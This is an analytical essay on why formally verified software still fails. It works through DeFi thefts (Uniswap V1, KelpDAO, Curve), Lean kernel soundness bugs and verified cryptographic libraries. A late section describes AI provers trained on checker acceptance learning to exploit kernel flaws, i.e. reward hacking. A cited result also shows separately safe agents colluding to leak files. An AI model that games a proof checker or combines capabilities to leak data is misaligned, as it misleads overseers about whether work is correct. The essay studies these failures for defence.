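Guarantees are harder to combine when components depend on each other in a loop. For example, if two price contracts copy each other's price, each is correct provided the other is. Both guarantees still hold when both contracts report a million dollars for a token worth ten dollars, so the argument is circular and doesn't prove that either price is correct.

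The way out is to argue step by step in time. If both contracts start below $100 and each copies the price that the other reported a moment earlier, neither can ever reach $100. Capucci and Myers require two facts about each part:

safe state now, and acceptable input now → safe state next

safe state now → output now satisfies the guarantee.

Each part's output depends only on its present state, so two parts in safe states produce outputs that meet their guarantees. If those outputs are acceptable inputs for the other part, both parts will stay in safe states at every later step. This requires each part to finish its step before anything acts on the result.

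### Uniswap V1 and a token that ran other code

The first version of Uniswap paired each token with ether and kept the product of the two reserves constant. In 2018 the company Runtime Verification wrote a formal specification of this pricing rule and analysed the rounding errors that arise when it is computed in whole numbers. The analysis concerned the arithmetic of a trade, which it treated as a single step from one pair of reserves to the next.

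The contract carries out a trade as two transfers. Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens, and a trader sells it 25 tokens for 20 ether. The product of the two balances is 10,000 before and after the trade, but if the ether leaves first, the product is briefly 80 × 100, or 8,000. The formal rule omits this intermediate state, which makes no difference with an ordinary token because nobody can act between the transfers.

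One pool held imBTC, a token worth one bitcoin. It followed the ERC-777 standard, which lets a transfer call code belonging to the sender or recipient. That code could call the exchange again before the first trade had finished (reentrancy), and the exchange would then calculate a price from half-updated reserves. On 18 April 2020 an attacker drained roughly $300,000 from the pool, according to DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH*.

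*Hackers steal $25 million worth of cryptocurrency from Lendf.me platform*, a news report from that week, says that OpenZeppelin had published an exploit in July 2019 and that Tokenlon, the company behind imBTC, believed the attackers had used it. The danger was publicly known, but nobody could change the Uniswap contract, and anyone could open a pool for any token.

Tokenlon suspended transfers of imBTC after the attack. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that Tokenlon resumed them once its partners had confirmed that they were fine. About sixteen hours later, one of those partners, the lending service Lendf.Me, reported that it was under attack too. Lendf.Me lost $25 million, which the attacker later returned, according to The Defiant. Tokenlon said that the token standard had no known vulnerabilities but that "the combination" with these contracts enabled the attacks.

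The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) reports that Lendf.Me's chief executive called the attack his failure. That seems fair, since the lender chose which tokens to accept. The Uniswap loss is a clearer composition failure. The token's transfers worked as its standard allows, and the pricing rule was sound for complete trades, but nobody had shown that a trade would always finish before the next one began.

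A contract can use a lock to reject new calls until the current one is complete, which enforces the assumption that calls do not overlap. A proof can then allow for any behavior by the token during a transfer. The lock protects only the contract that has it, so another service that reads an exchange's price in the middle of a trade may still get a wrong number.

### KelpDAO: one verifier behind the bridge

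Kelp takes deposits of ether, stakes them and issues a token called rsETH in return. To make rsETH usable on other blockchains, it ran a bridge built on LayerZero, a system for sending messages between blockchains. An adapter contract on Ethereum locked rsETH while the bridge created the same number of tokens elsewhere. If someone destroyed tokens on the other blockchain, a message instructed the adapter to release the locked ones. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* states the invariant that should always have held:

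rsETH locked on Ethereum ≥ rsETH created on all other blockchains.

A contract on Ethereum can't read another blockchain, so the adapter relied on outside verifiers to confirm that messages were genuine. Kelp's bridge required only one verifier, which LayerZero operated. On 18 April 2026 that verifier confirmed a forged message. The adapter released 116,500 rsETH (about $292 million) of the 116,723 it held, although nobody had destroyed any tokens on the other blockchain.

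Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) points out that Kelp had commissioned audits of its contracts and that the adapter worked as its designers intended. The number of verifiers was a setting, outside the scope of the audit. None of the published accounts mentions a formal proof of the adapter, so the loss is not the failure of one. A proof could easily have missed the problem, however. At Bonzo Lend, it would have helped to prove that the contract accepts a price only if an authorised signer has signed it. The equivalent rule at Kelp held throughout the attack:

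adapter releases tokens → the required verifier confirmed the message.

Holders of rsETH needed a stronger one:

adapter releases tokens → someone destroyed as many tokens on the other blockchain.

The stronger rule follows only if the verifier never confirms a false message. According to LayerZero's incident report, attackers had corrupted servers from which the verifier read blockchain data. Those servers kept giving correct data to LayerZero's monitoring tools, so the tools detected nothing wrong. A runtime monitor with its own source of data might have detected the attack. According to Aave, the other blockchain's counter showed only 307 sent messages when Ethereum accepted number 308.

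The companies disagreed about who was responsible. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp's choice of a single verifier. OpenZeppelin notes that LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers but that the default was one. In a statement quoted in The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack*, LayerZero later conceded that it had been wrong to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions. Its full post-mortem in May added that Kelp had reduced its required verifiers from two to one. According to The Defiant, Kelp replied that LayerZero had approved the change. Each company could thus believe that the other had taken care of the assumption.

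Runtime Verification describes how a formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed the weakness, but does not publish such a model. The modeller would have to list the verifier as a component and ask what happens if an attacker controls it. With only one verifier, the attacker can release everything in the adapter. The modeller would also trace the stolen tokens to the lenders that accepted them. This analysis would have suggested adding verifiers and limiting how much the contracts release or accept at once.

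Runtime Verification sells this kind of modelling and is describing the model after the event. Still, a designer needs no special foresight to ask the question about the verifier, since it applies to every outside party whose reports a contract accepts. Adding verifiers helps to the extent that they fail independently. Two that read from the same corrupted servers could both confirm the same forgery, much as two exchanges showed similar wrong prices for dai at Compound.

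### What happened to the lenders

The attacker deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH with Aave and borrowed ether tokens worth about $193 million against it. Aave began freezing rsETH about an hour and a half after the forged message. The loans were within Aave's limits at the price its oracle reported, and Aave writes that its contracts, oracles and liquidations "functioned as designed".

Aave's potential losses depended on how Kelp distributed the loss among rsETH tokens. If Kelp spread it over all of them, each would lose 15% of its value. Many borrowers owed up to 95% of the value of their collateral, so a loan of $95 against $100 of rsETH would have only about $85 behind it. Aave estimated its total bad debt in this case at $123.7 million. If the loss fell only on rsETH outside Ethereum, those tokens would lose 74% of their value and the bad debt would be $230.1 million. The pool of wrapped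 ether (ether in the form of an ordinary token) on the Mantle blockchain would then lose 71% of its deposits.

Ordinary depositors felt the effects before anyone had settled the loss. All the wrapped ether in Aave's pools on five blockchains was out on loan, so the pools had almost nothing to pay withdrawals with. LayerZero had announced the day after the theft that there was "zero contagion to any other cross-chain assets or applications". That may be true of other tokens on its network, but the theft also affected lenders such as Aave.

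Some of the damage was recoverable. A follow-up on Aave's forum reports that the security council of Arbitrum, one of the affected blockchains, froze 30,766 ether in an address belonging to the attacker. Several DeFi organisations also contributed to a recovery fund called DeFi United, according to a proposal published by Goverland (2026).

It is less clear which lenders had verified code. Certora's 2020 proofs covered the second version of Aave, but the affected markets ran the third, and Aave's incident report does not mention what anyone had proved about the third version. Runtime Verification writes that other major lenders also accepted rsETH, but it doesn't name them or discuss their proofs. Even a proof that every loan is within the limit at the reported price would not have prevented the loss. Aave needed rsETH to keep its backing, Kelp's bridge preserved that backing only if the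 verifier was right, and the verifier was right only if its servers were uncompromised. Once the servers were compromised, every contract that depended on them could follow its rules and the lenders could still lose money.

### Defining a safe combination

Babel and colleagues, whose work on extractable value the previous section described, also proposed a test for whether a new contract is safe to add. Adding it should not raise the amount that a participant can extract from the whole blockchain by more than a small fraction ε:

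value extractable afterwards ≤ (1 + ε) × value extractable before.

Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, argue that this compares the wrong totals. In one of their examples, an existing contract and a new one each hold one token, and an adversary can take either token but not both. The total the adversary can take is one token both before and after the new contract is added, so the new contract passes even with ε = 0, although it can lose everything it has. A contract that gives tokens away on purpose raises this total and may fail the test even if it never interacts with other contracts.

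Their alternative, which they first put forward in *DeFi composability as MEV non-interference* (2023), considers only what the new contracts can lose. MEV stands for maximal extractable value. The new contracts Δ pass if

*L*(Δ, all contracts) = *L*(Δ, Δ alone),

where *L* is the largest loss that an adversary can inflict on Δ, first by calling any contract on the blockchain and then by calling only those in Δ. If the two numbers are equal, the rest of the blockchain gives an adversary no extra power to do harm. The measure counts losses whether or not the adversary profits, so it includes attackers who only want to cause damage.

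A betting contract pays its buyer 10 ether if a token's price reaches 2 ether. It reads the price from an automated exchange that holds 600 ether and 600 tokens, so the price is 1 ether. An adversary who can call only the betting contract can take nothing from it. But an adversary who can also trade on the exchange, and has 300 ether to spend, can push the price to 2.25 ether and collect the 10 ether, so the combination fails the test. It would pass if the price came from an oracle that only its owner could set, provided that the owner was not the adversary.

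To apply the test, a designer has to know the code of every contract that the new one calls, directly or indirectly. Bartoletti and colleagues prove that, against an adversary with unlimited money, the designer can ignore all other contracts if those the new one depends on behave the same way for every caller. This is valuable in an open system because it covers contracts that strangers have yet to write. Against an adversary with limited money, the designer must also rule out harmful flows of tokens, since a stranger's contract might supply the token an attack requires.

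Under this definition, an existing system may be harmless to each of two new contracts separately but harmful to the two together, so checking contracts one at a time is not enough. Contracts that never hold tokens, such as those that pass a trade on to the best exchange, always satisfy the definition because they have nothing to lose, even though their users may still get a bad price.

The framework would also have been hard to apply to both thefts above. Its model has tokens built in rather than as contracts with their own code, so a transfer cannot call anything, and some of the theorems exclude contracts that call each other back, which rules out the imBTC attack. In the Kelp case, the natural choice of adversary is someone whose account does not appear in any of the contracts. The verifier's account would appear there, so it would be treated as trusted. The framework also takes market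 prices as fixed and does not count frozen funds as a loss, but Aave's depositors were hurt by a fall in the value of rsETH and a shortage of ether to withdraw. Bartoletti and colleagues acknowledge the limits concerning callbacks, prices and frozen funds.

### Combining proofs of stability

For a power grid or a robot arm, engineers often want to prove stability, meaning that the system settles down again after a disturbance. Two stable machines can be unstable together. Let *x* and *y* be the errors in two machines that disturb each other with strength *k*:

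rate of change of *x* = −*x* + *ky*

rate of change of *y* = −*y* + *kx*.

Each machine is stable on its own, because its error decays to zero when the other's error is zero and stays bounded when the other's does. When both errors are 10, each shrinks at 5 per second if *k* = 0.5, but grows at 2 per second, and then faster, if *k* = 1.2.

The standard way to prove stability uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from rest that must fall whenever the disturbance is small enough. Capucci and Myers give a rule for combining such proofs. In effect, the connections between the parts may slow the decay of errors, but errors of every size must still shrink. In the example, the sum of two positive errors changes at a rate of −(1 − *k*)(*x* + *y*), so *k* must be less than 1.

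An engineer can apply the rule without knowing how the other machine works inside, but knowing that the machine is stable isn't enough. The engineer needs figures for how strongly it reacts to disturbances and how large its outputs can be, and somebody has to keep those figures correct after repairs and upgrades.

Capucci and Myers leave practical software for later work. ARIA funded their research as part of its Safeguarded AI programme, which now depends heavily on this line of theory. The blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* lists Myers's general framework for building systems out of smaller parts as one of the three things the programme will concentrate on.

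### When anyone can add a part

Assume-guarantee reasoning works best when one organisation controls the list of parts. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse a component that lacks the required guarantee. On a public blockchain, the developers of an exchange may not know which tokens people will trade on it, and they can't ask the author of a future token to prove anything.

One response is to admit only approved parts, as lenders do when they choose which tokens to accept as collateral. But approval can go out of date. If a lender had checked Kelp's bridge when it required two verifiers, the result would no longer have applied after Kelp changed that setting. The same thing can happen within one company, as when Balancer's composable pools replaced a function that the older rounding code relied on.

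The problem also arises outside finance. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that AI agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together when a harmful result requires a combination of capabilities. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but they may be able to do so together if they can communicate with each other. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this.

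A designer can also limit the damage without knowing much about the other parts. Suppose a lender accepts at most $20 million of a token as collateral and lends at most 95% of its value. Interest aside, it can lose no more than $19 million on those loans, even if the token becomes worthless for some unforeseen reason. If the price is correct at the time of each loan, this bound follows from the lender's own code, so a prover can check it. A low limit also turns away honest borrowers, so lenders are reluctant to set one.

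Separate limits don't protect a lender from many tokens failing at once. Fifty such tokens could cost it $950 million if they all relied on the same verifier. This concern is realistic because, according to data cited by ForkLog, about 47% of applications on LayerZero had a single-verifier arrangement similar to Kelp's at the time of the theft. To set a joint limit, the lender would have to find out which tokens share a verifier and keep checking as their issuers change the settings.

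## The software a proof relies on: compilers, runtimes and proof checkers

Even when a proof derives a limit on losses entirely from a lender's own code, the limit protects depositors only if the network runs the code as the proof describes. This depends on the trusted base, which consists of the compiler, the runtime (support software for tasks such as reserving memory), the hardware and the proof checker.

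A compiler or runtime fault makes the program that runs behave differently from the one the team proved correct, whereas MakerDAO's contracts apparently still followed their specifications when its keepers failed to bid. If the proof checker is faulty, the theorem itself may be false. These faults can also affect everyone who uses the same software, however carefully they wrote their own specifications. But a compiler has a definite standard for what it should do with each program, so engineers can test it or prove it correct in advance, which nobody can do for bidders in a market crash.

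### Vyper: correct source, faulty bytecode

Vyper is a Python-like language for writing Ethereum contracts, and the automated exchange Curve used it for its pools. The language has a built-in lock against reentrancy, the weakness behind the imBTC theft. Developers can give several functions the same named lock, so that nobody can call the others while one is running. But three 2021 versions of the compiler gave each function a separate lock, even when the names matched.

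On 30 July 2023, attackers used this fault to drain several Curve pools. Behnke (2023) estimates in *Explained* that the attackers took $70 million, and that friendly hackers reduced the final loss to about $52 million by exploiting the same fault.

BlockSec's *Curve Incident* (2024) attributes the loss to the compiler, which produced faulty bytecode from source code that wasn't at fault. None of these accounts mentions a formal proof of the pools, so the loss isn't a case of a proof failing. But a proof about the source code would have remained true during the theft. Etherscan's "Verified" label wouldn't have helped either, because recompiling the source with the same compiler version reproduces the fault. A proof about the bytecode, like those for MakerDAO, could have exposed the fault if the specification covered calls between functions that share a lock.

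According to the Vyper team's post-mortem, the developers introduced the fault while fixing an earlier version that stored locks in the same place as ordinary data. They dropped the check that gave each name only one lock, and they had no test in which two functions shared a lock. They corrected the mistake in November 2021, but at first described it as only wasting storage space. Nobody realised that it endangered contracts already in use, so the team didn't warn the contracts' owners. A new compiler doesn't repair contracts that an old one has compiled, and vulnerable pools still held money twenty months later.

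### lean-zip: no memory errors where the proof applied

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent doing the testing, a version of Claude, wouldn't know that the code came with proofs. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the code on some 105 million generated inputs, with tools that detect memory errors.

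A search for faults in a partly verified Lean program found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the Lean runtime. When a program asked for an enormous amount of memory, a calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved far too little, so incoming data could overwrite other parts of memory. This fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. The other was in the unverified ZIP archive parser. It relied on the size stated in a file without checking it, so a small file with a false size could crash the program.

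The verified code did well in the test, but this is weaker evidence for the compression theorem than one would expect from the number of runs. The agent was mainly looking for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified code. No theorems had been proved about the parser, for example, and the only overflow the agent reached through it was in the runtime.

The proof also covered less than its promoters implied. According to kirancodes.me, they presented lean-zip as correct "end to end" and free of implementation bugs. Someone opening an archive from a stranger would reasonably have expected that to include the parser, which the proof did not cover. The theorem above applies only to data that lean-zip itself has compressed, but an attacker can send any file.

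Earlier tests of verified software had similar results. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in the unverified front end of the CompCert compiler but none in its verified optimisation stages. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that coordinate several computers. None was in the verified protocols. Most were in the thin layer of code that connected the protocols to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools.

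### libcrux: proofs that the prover skipped

The company Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F\*, a language with its own prover, so that parts of the library can be verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

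The proofs also relied on unverified platform-specific code. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that the same input produced different keys on two kinds of computer because libcrux used incorrect fallback code on processors that lack a particular instruction.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules and that users must also trust hax, F\*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He described a similar experience with HACL\*, an older library with 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, the team twice found errors in the specifications, but users more commonly found bugs in the connecting code. He wrote that nobody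 had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

Symbolic Software, Kobeissi's firm, disagreed. The firm's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) identifies two wrong specifications and a false lemma, an intermediate statement in a proof. One specification describes a function that should return zero when given zero, but its formula gives 832 under one setting. The lemma implies that numbers as large as 4,095 fit in a single bit.

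The specifications contained errors that the running code did not, so a prover that compared the two should have reported a mismatch. But the project's default settings made the prover accept the relevant modules without checking them, even though Cryspen's documentation listed them as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass a fresh verification of all the code, yet Symbolic Software found no automated check that turned on the skipped proofs.

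Bhargavan's statement is defensible if "verified code" means only the code that users run. But a proof that the prover has skipped gives no assurance, even if the code is correct. Kobeissi's fourth finding in the specifications and proofs was a false description of how a processor multiplies numbers. The prover accepted this description without proof, as an axiom, so any theorem that relied on it was unreliable.

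Cryspen fixed some of the faults and, in its security advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of them. The dispute was bitter, and Symbolic Software also sells security work, but the company's evidence comes from public code. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though he reports that the two projects differed greatly in how clearly they documented their scope and in whether they ran their proofs automatically.

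Even if every proof is run, the translation from Rust to Lean must still be trusted. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, cite an analysis showing that the translation tool hax changes the meaning of certain Rust patterns, and they kept to simpler code to avoid the problem. A compiler can also weaken security even when it preserves every result. Programmers write cryptographic code to take the same time whatever the secret key is, but Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes undo this. An attacker who measures the timing may then learn something about the key.

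### A false proof that Lean accepted

Lean's kernel checks whether each proof follows the rules of logic. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a long-standing problem about whole numbers. He had produced it with the help of AI, and the kernel accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a flaw in the kernel and used it to prove a contradiction.

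A single contradiction is enough to prove any statement. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, which could be used to prove that an empty lending pool holds a million dollars.

The kernel did not check part of certain complex definitions. Lean's ordinary front end does check that part, so users were unlikely to run into the flaw by accident. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Lean (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day. Users can recheck their old proofs with the new kernel, which is much easier than repairing a contract that cannot change.

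Kumar's proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, takes this as evidence that a second check was not enough. The post-mortem gives a more optimistic reading, because the proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs and nanoda's developer had already fixed the one in nanoda. This seems the better reading, but a second check is only useful if the checkers are up to date and actually independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

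The July flaw was one of several. Less than a week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 10 August, Lean released fixes for several more, including one that affected its recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Brossard reports that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had predicted that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs.

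A proof can also depend on software outside the kernel, even when the kernel works correctly. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text operation for which Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different answers. Lean has an option that lets a proof use the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. With that option, the two answers produced a contradiction, and therefore a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean lists the extra assumption when a user asks what a theorem depends on, so a careful reader could have noticed it.

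### When an AI writes the proofs

In May 2026, Klaus and colleagues wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness" because the kernel checks every proof, but this is true only if the kernel is correct. A mathematician checking whether a theorem is true has no reason to look for a flaw in the kernel. But if developers train an AI system by rewarding it for each proof the kernel accepts, exploiting a flaw earns the same reward as solving the problem. Training can therefore make a rare fault matter much more, just as a planner can favour the few situations where its world model is wrong.

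In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, formal-methods specialist Max predicts that within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will pass Lean's recommended checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny. The proof could rely on a bug in Lean or prove a subtly wrong statement of the result. Max has bet $256 on this with Thomas, another formal-methods specialist. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, consistently produces models that cheat.

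Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks experts will catch a false proof sooner. They can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel will probably fail another test. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code produces an error. Anyone who reviewed that proof could tell it was cheating, which supports Thomas's view. However, Kumar published it partly to promote his company's verified proof checker, and he may not have tried hard to hide the trick.

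Longer proofs are harder to review. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of Signal's software. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody is likely to read in full. People could instead review the specifications and processor descriptions that the proofs rest on, which total about 26,000 lines, but they would then depend on the proof checker's kernel to reject bad proofs.

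Chaudhuri and colleagues proved these properties of the machine code itself, so a compiler bug like Vyper's could not make the running program differ from the proved one. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by AI, takes a similar approach for six families of processors. Both projects still rely on a model of each processor's instructions, and a mistake in that model could undermine a proof, as the false multiplication rule did in libcrux. Engineers can test these models against real processors, as Nethermind tested its model of Ethereum. But Max points out that some attacks exploit the physics of a chip, which these models leave out.

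## Which cause explains which failure

When Lean accepted a false proof, a flaw in the kernel was enough to explain it. Most of the DeFi losses had several causes, so it takes a test to decide which to call the main one. The test is to look for the single change to the verification work that would have exposed the failure before deployment:

- If the change is to prove a further property, the main cause is a specification gap.
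- If it is to use a truer model of the surroundings, the main cause is a world-model error.
- If it is to prove the connected parts together, the main cause is a composition failure.
- If it is to use a sounder compiler, runtime or proof checker, the main cause lies in the trusted base.

Where nobody had proved anything, the question becomes what a proof of the failed part would have needed.

Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, came close to running this test on the Curve pools. Baek used Lean to prove statements about bytecode already on Ethereum, and compared two versions of a pool whose source code used the same named lock. With the bytecode from a faulty Vyper compiler, Baek's model of Ethereum ran the overlapping calls that the lock should have blocked. With the bytecode from a corrected compiler, Baek proved that the lock blocks them. The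 second pool is a later version, so the compiler may not be the only difference, but the compiler produces the lock, which is the part that failed.

The table applies the test to the main incidents so far. "None reported" means that published accounts mention no formal proof.

| Incident | Property proved | Part that failed | Main cause | Contributing cause | Was that part inside the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
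| Balancer v2, 2025 | Two rules about pool shares | Rounding in swaps | Specification gap | Simplified arithmetic in the model | Partly: the contract was, but no rule covered fair swaps |
| Euler, 2023 | Unlisted properties of the 2021 code | A function added in 2022 | Specification gap | No automated test of account health | No |
| Compound, 2020 | Unnamed properties | The dai price on Coinbase | World-model error | A second price source that rose too | No |
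| MakerDAO, 2020 | What each core function does | Competition between bidders | World-model error | Settings that left little time to bid | No |
| Uniswap V1, 2020 | The pricing rule and its rounding | A trade that another call interrupted | Composition failure | A model that treated a trade as one step | No |
| lean-zip runtime, 2026 (no loss) | Decompression reverses compression | Memory allocation in Lean | Trusted base | A parser that trusted sizes stated in files | No |
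| libcrux, 2026 (no known theft) | Behaviour of selected modules | Mostly code outside those modules | Specification gap | Settings that skipped some proofs | Mostly not |
| Lean kernel, 2026 (no loss) | A false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | The kernel | Trusted base | An outdated second checker | No: the proof relied on it |
| Curve, 2023 | None reported | Locks produced by the Vyper compiler | Trusted base | No test of two functions sharing a lock | No proof |
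| KelpDAO, 2026 | None reported | The verifier behind the bridge | Composition failure | Trust in a single verifier | No proof |
| Bonzo Lend, 2026 | None reported | The oracle's signature check | Specification gap | No limit on sudden price changes | No proof |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | None reported | The price configuration | Specification gap | A test that was too weak | No proof |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | None reported | The sale value of the collateral | World-model error | Possibly an unwritten requirement | No proof |

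As far as published accounts show, none of the financial losses involved code that violated a property proved for that version. This is unsurprising, because a valid proof rules out such violations within its model. One could have occurred only if the model of the code was inaccurate or a tool was faulty.

### Balancer and KelpDAO

Two changes might have helped the Balancer verification expose the error: adding a rule about fair swaps and replacing the simplified price calculation with exact arithmetic. Exact arithmetic alone would not have exposed it, because both of the proved rules hold even when a swap undercharges. The new rule alone might have been enough. In the code that Certora published after the attack, the contract rounds the requested amount before it calculates the price, so a model that simplified only the calculation could still have contained the fault. If the simplification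 did hide the error, the team would have needed both changes. The specification gap is the main cause because the team needed the new rule in either case. Trail of Bits likewise concludes that developers must document and test their invariants thoroughly, because the rule of thumb that rounding should favour the protocol no longer catches every case.

The KelpDAO theft is harder to classify. Kelp's adapter met its own specification. If the verifier's job was only to report what its servers showed, it met its specification too, and the theft would be a composition failure. But if its job was to confirm only genuine messages, the verifier failed, and the adapter's design contained a false assumption about it.

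A joint proof would have had to show that the verifier never confirms a false message. Nobody could have proved that, because the servers depended on people whom an attacker could deceive. LayerZero traces the break-in to 6 March 2026, six weeks before the theft, when an attacker tricked one of its developers. A more accurate model, in which the verifier may be wrong, would have exposed the same weakness, so attempting the joint proof and building that model would have been almost the same work.

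Composition failure still seems the better label, because the damage depended on how Kelp had connected the parts. LayerZero reports that the attack compromised no other application, although the attackers may not have tried any others.

The test identifies a cause but doesn't settle who was responsible, because either Kelp or LayerZero could probably have prevented the failure. Kelp could have required a second verifier, and LayerZero could have refused to act as the only one, as it now does.

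### Whether the four causes are distinct

A good objection to this scheme is that the same loss can count as a specification gap or a world-model error, depending on how the team wrote its theorem, as the 75% lending example showed. Whenever an assumption turns out to be false, a critic can say that the team should have required the property without it. The same argument applies to the other causes, since the team could have required the contract to be safe with any token or any compiler. A critic can also recast a specification gap as a false assumption. In Balancer's case, the assumption would be that two rules about pool shares were enough to protect depositors.

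The cause assigned to a failure can also depend on whose proof is in question. The false SAUCE price was an error about the outside world for Bonzo, but for Supra, which ran the oracle, it was a bug in its own contract.

Fonseca and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the bugs they found in verified distributed systems by location. In one system, the servers relied on the network to deliver every message exactly once but used a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. This bug involves both a false assumption and missing code. Fonseca and colleagues listed it under the connecting code, where a developer would fix it.

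It is still useful to separate the four causes because they need different remedies. One practical test is to write down the missing requirement and ask whether any code could satisfy it. At Balancer, code that rounded correctly would have satisfied a rule about fair swaps, so the team could have added the rule and fixed the code. But no auction code could guarantee that MakerDAO's auctions always cover the debt, because code can't supply bidders. The team has to keep assuming that enough bidders will take part, monitor whether they do, and limit the damage if they don't.

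Mango and KelpDAO are intermediate cases. No code could have met the full requirement, but the teams could have met a weaker one, such as a limit on losses.

Baek's work on Uniswap V2, the second version of the exchange, includes an assumption that no change to the exchange's code would remove. Baek measures the value of a pool share as

√(*r*₀ × *r*₁) / *T*,

where *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the reserves of the two tokens and *T* is the number of shares. With the exchange's protocol fee off, Baek proves that this value never falls, but only if the tokens don't reduce the pool's balances on their own. Some tokens do adjust their holders' balances automatically. If a pool has 100 of each token and 100 shares, the value per share is 1. If one token then cuts every balance by 10%, the value falls to about 0.95 once the pool updates its reserves, although nobody has made an unfair trade.

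Baek also caught a false assumption before it could do harm. Some earlier theorems assumed that the contracts Ethereum calls in every block contained no byte that looked like an instruction to call or create another contract. One of these contracts contains such bytes in its data. Baek proved the assumption false and replaced it with one that the real contracts satisfy.

### What the published counts measure

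No published count of DeFi failures sorts them by these four causes, but the counts give some idea of which faults cost money and how many a tool might have caught.

*Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, a 2023 conference paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, studied 516 serious bugs from 2021 and 2022. Auditors found 462 of them in contests held before launch, and the other 54 came from reports about deployed contracts. An outside user could have exploited 385 of the bugs, and existing tools could not detect 306 of those (79.5%). The paper counted a bug as detectable if any of 37 tools looked for that type of fault, and it assumed that the tools worked perfectly.

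Most of the tools look for general faults such as reentrancy, while most of the bugs broke rules specific to a particular kind of service. A prover can check such a rule once somebody has written it down, so the result reflects missing specifications more than weak provers. It does not mean that formal verification would miss four bugs in five. Zhang and colleagues also mention a loss of more than $80 million at Compound, caused by a calculation error that nine audits and formal verification had not caught. They do not say which property or version was verified, so it is unclear what the proof should have caught. They earned $102,660 in bounties by using their research to find new bugs.

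*Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous et al., 2023) tested five automatic tools on contracts from 127 attacks, which had cost $2.3 billion. The tools found the exploited fault in 11 cases, about 9%, all of them reentrancy. The paper estimates that tools that rely on written properties, including provers, could have prevented 47 of the attacks, or 37%. This estimate comes from classifying the attacks, without writing the properties or running the tools. The automatic tools caught only 11 of the 32 attacks whose type of fault they were built to detect, so 47 is probably too high for the types it covers. But it leaves out price manipulation, some of which a prover with a suitable model might catch.

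Chowdhary (2026), in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*, reports on a more recent study in which Tim Hall and Remo Stieger counted 72 flash loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, which cost $1.211 billion in total. Faults in the logic of a service accounted for 28% of the losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that, and manipulated prices accounted for the rest. These are shares of money lost, not of attacks, so a few large attacks can change them a lot. The largest loss, $197 million, matches Euler's, and an attack on a voting system took another $181 million. Together they make up 31% of the total.

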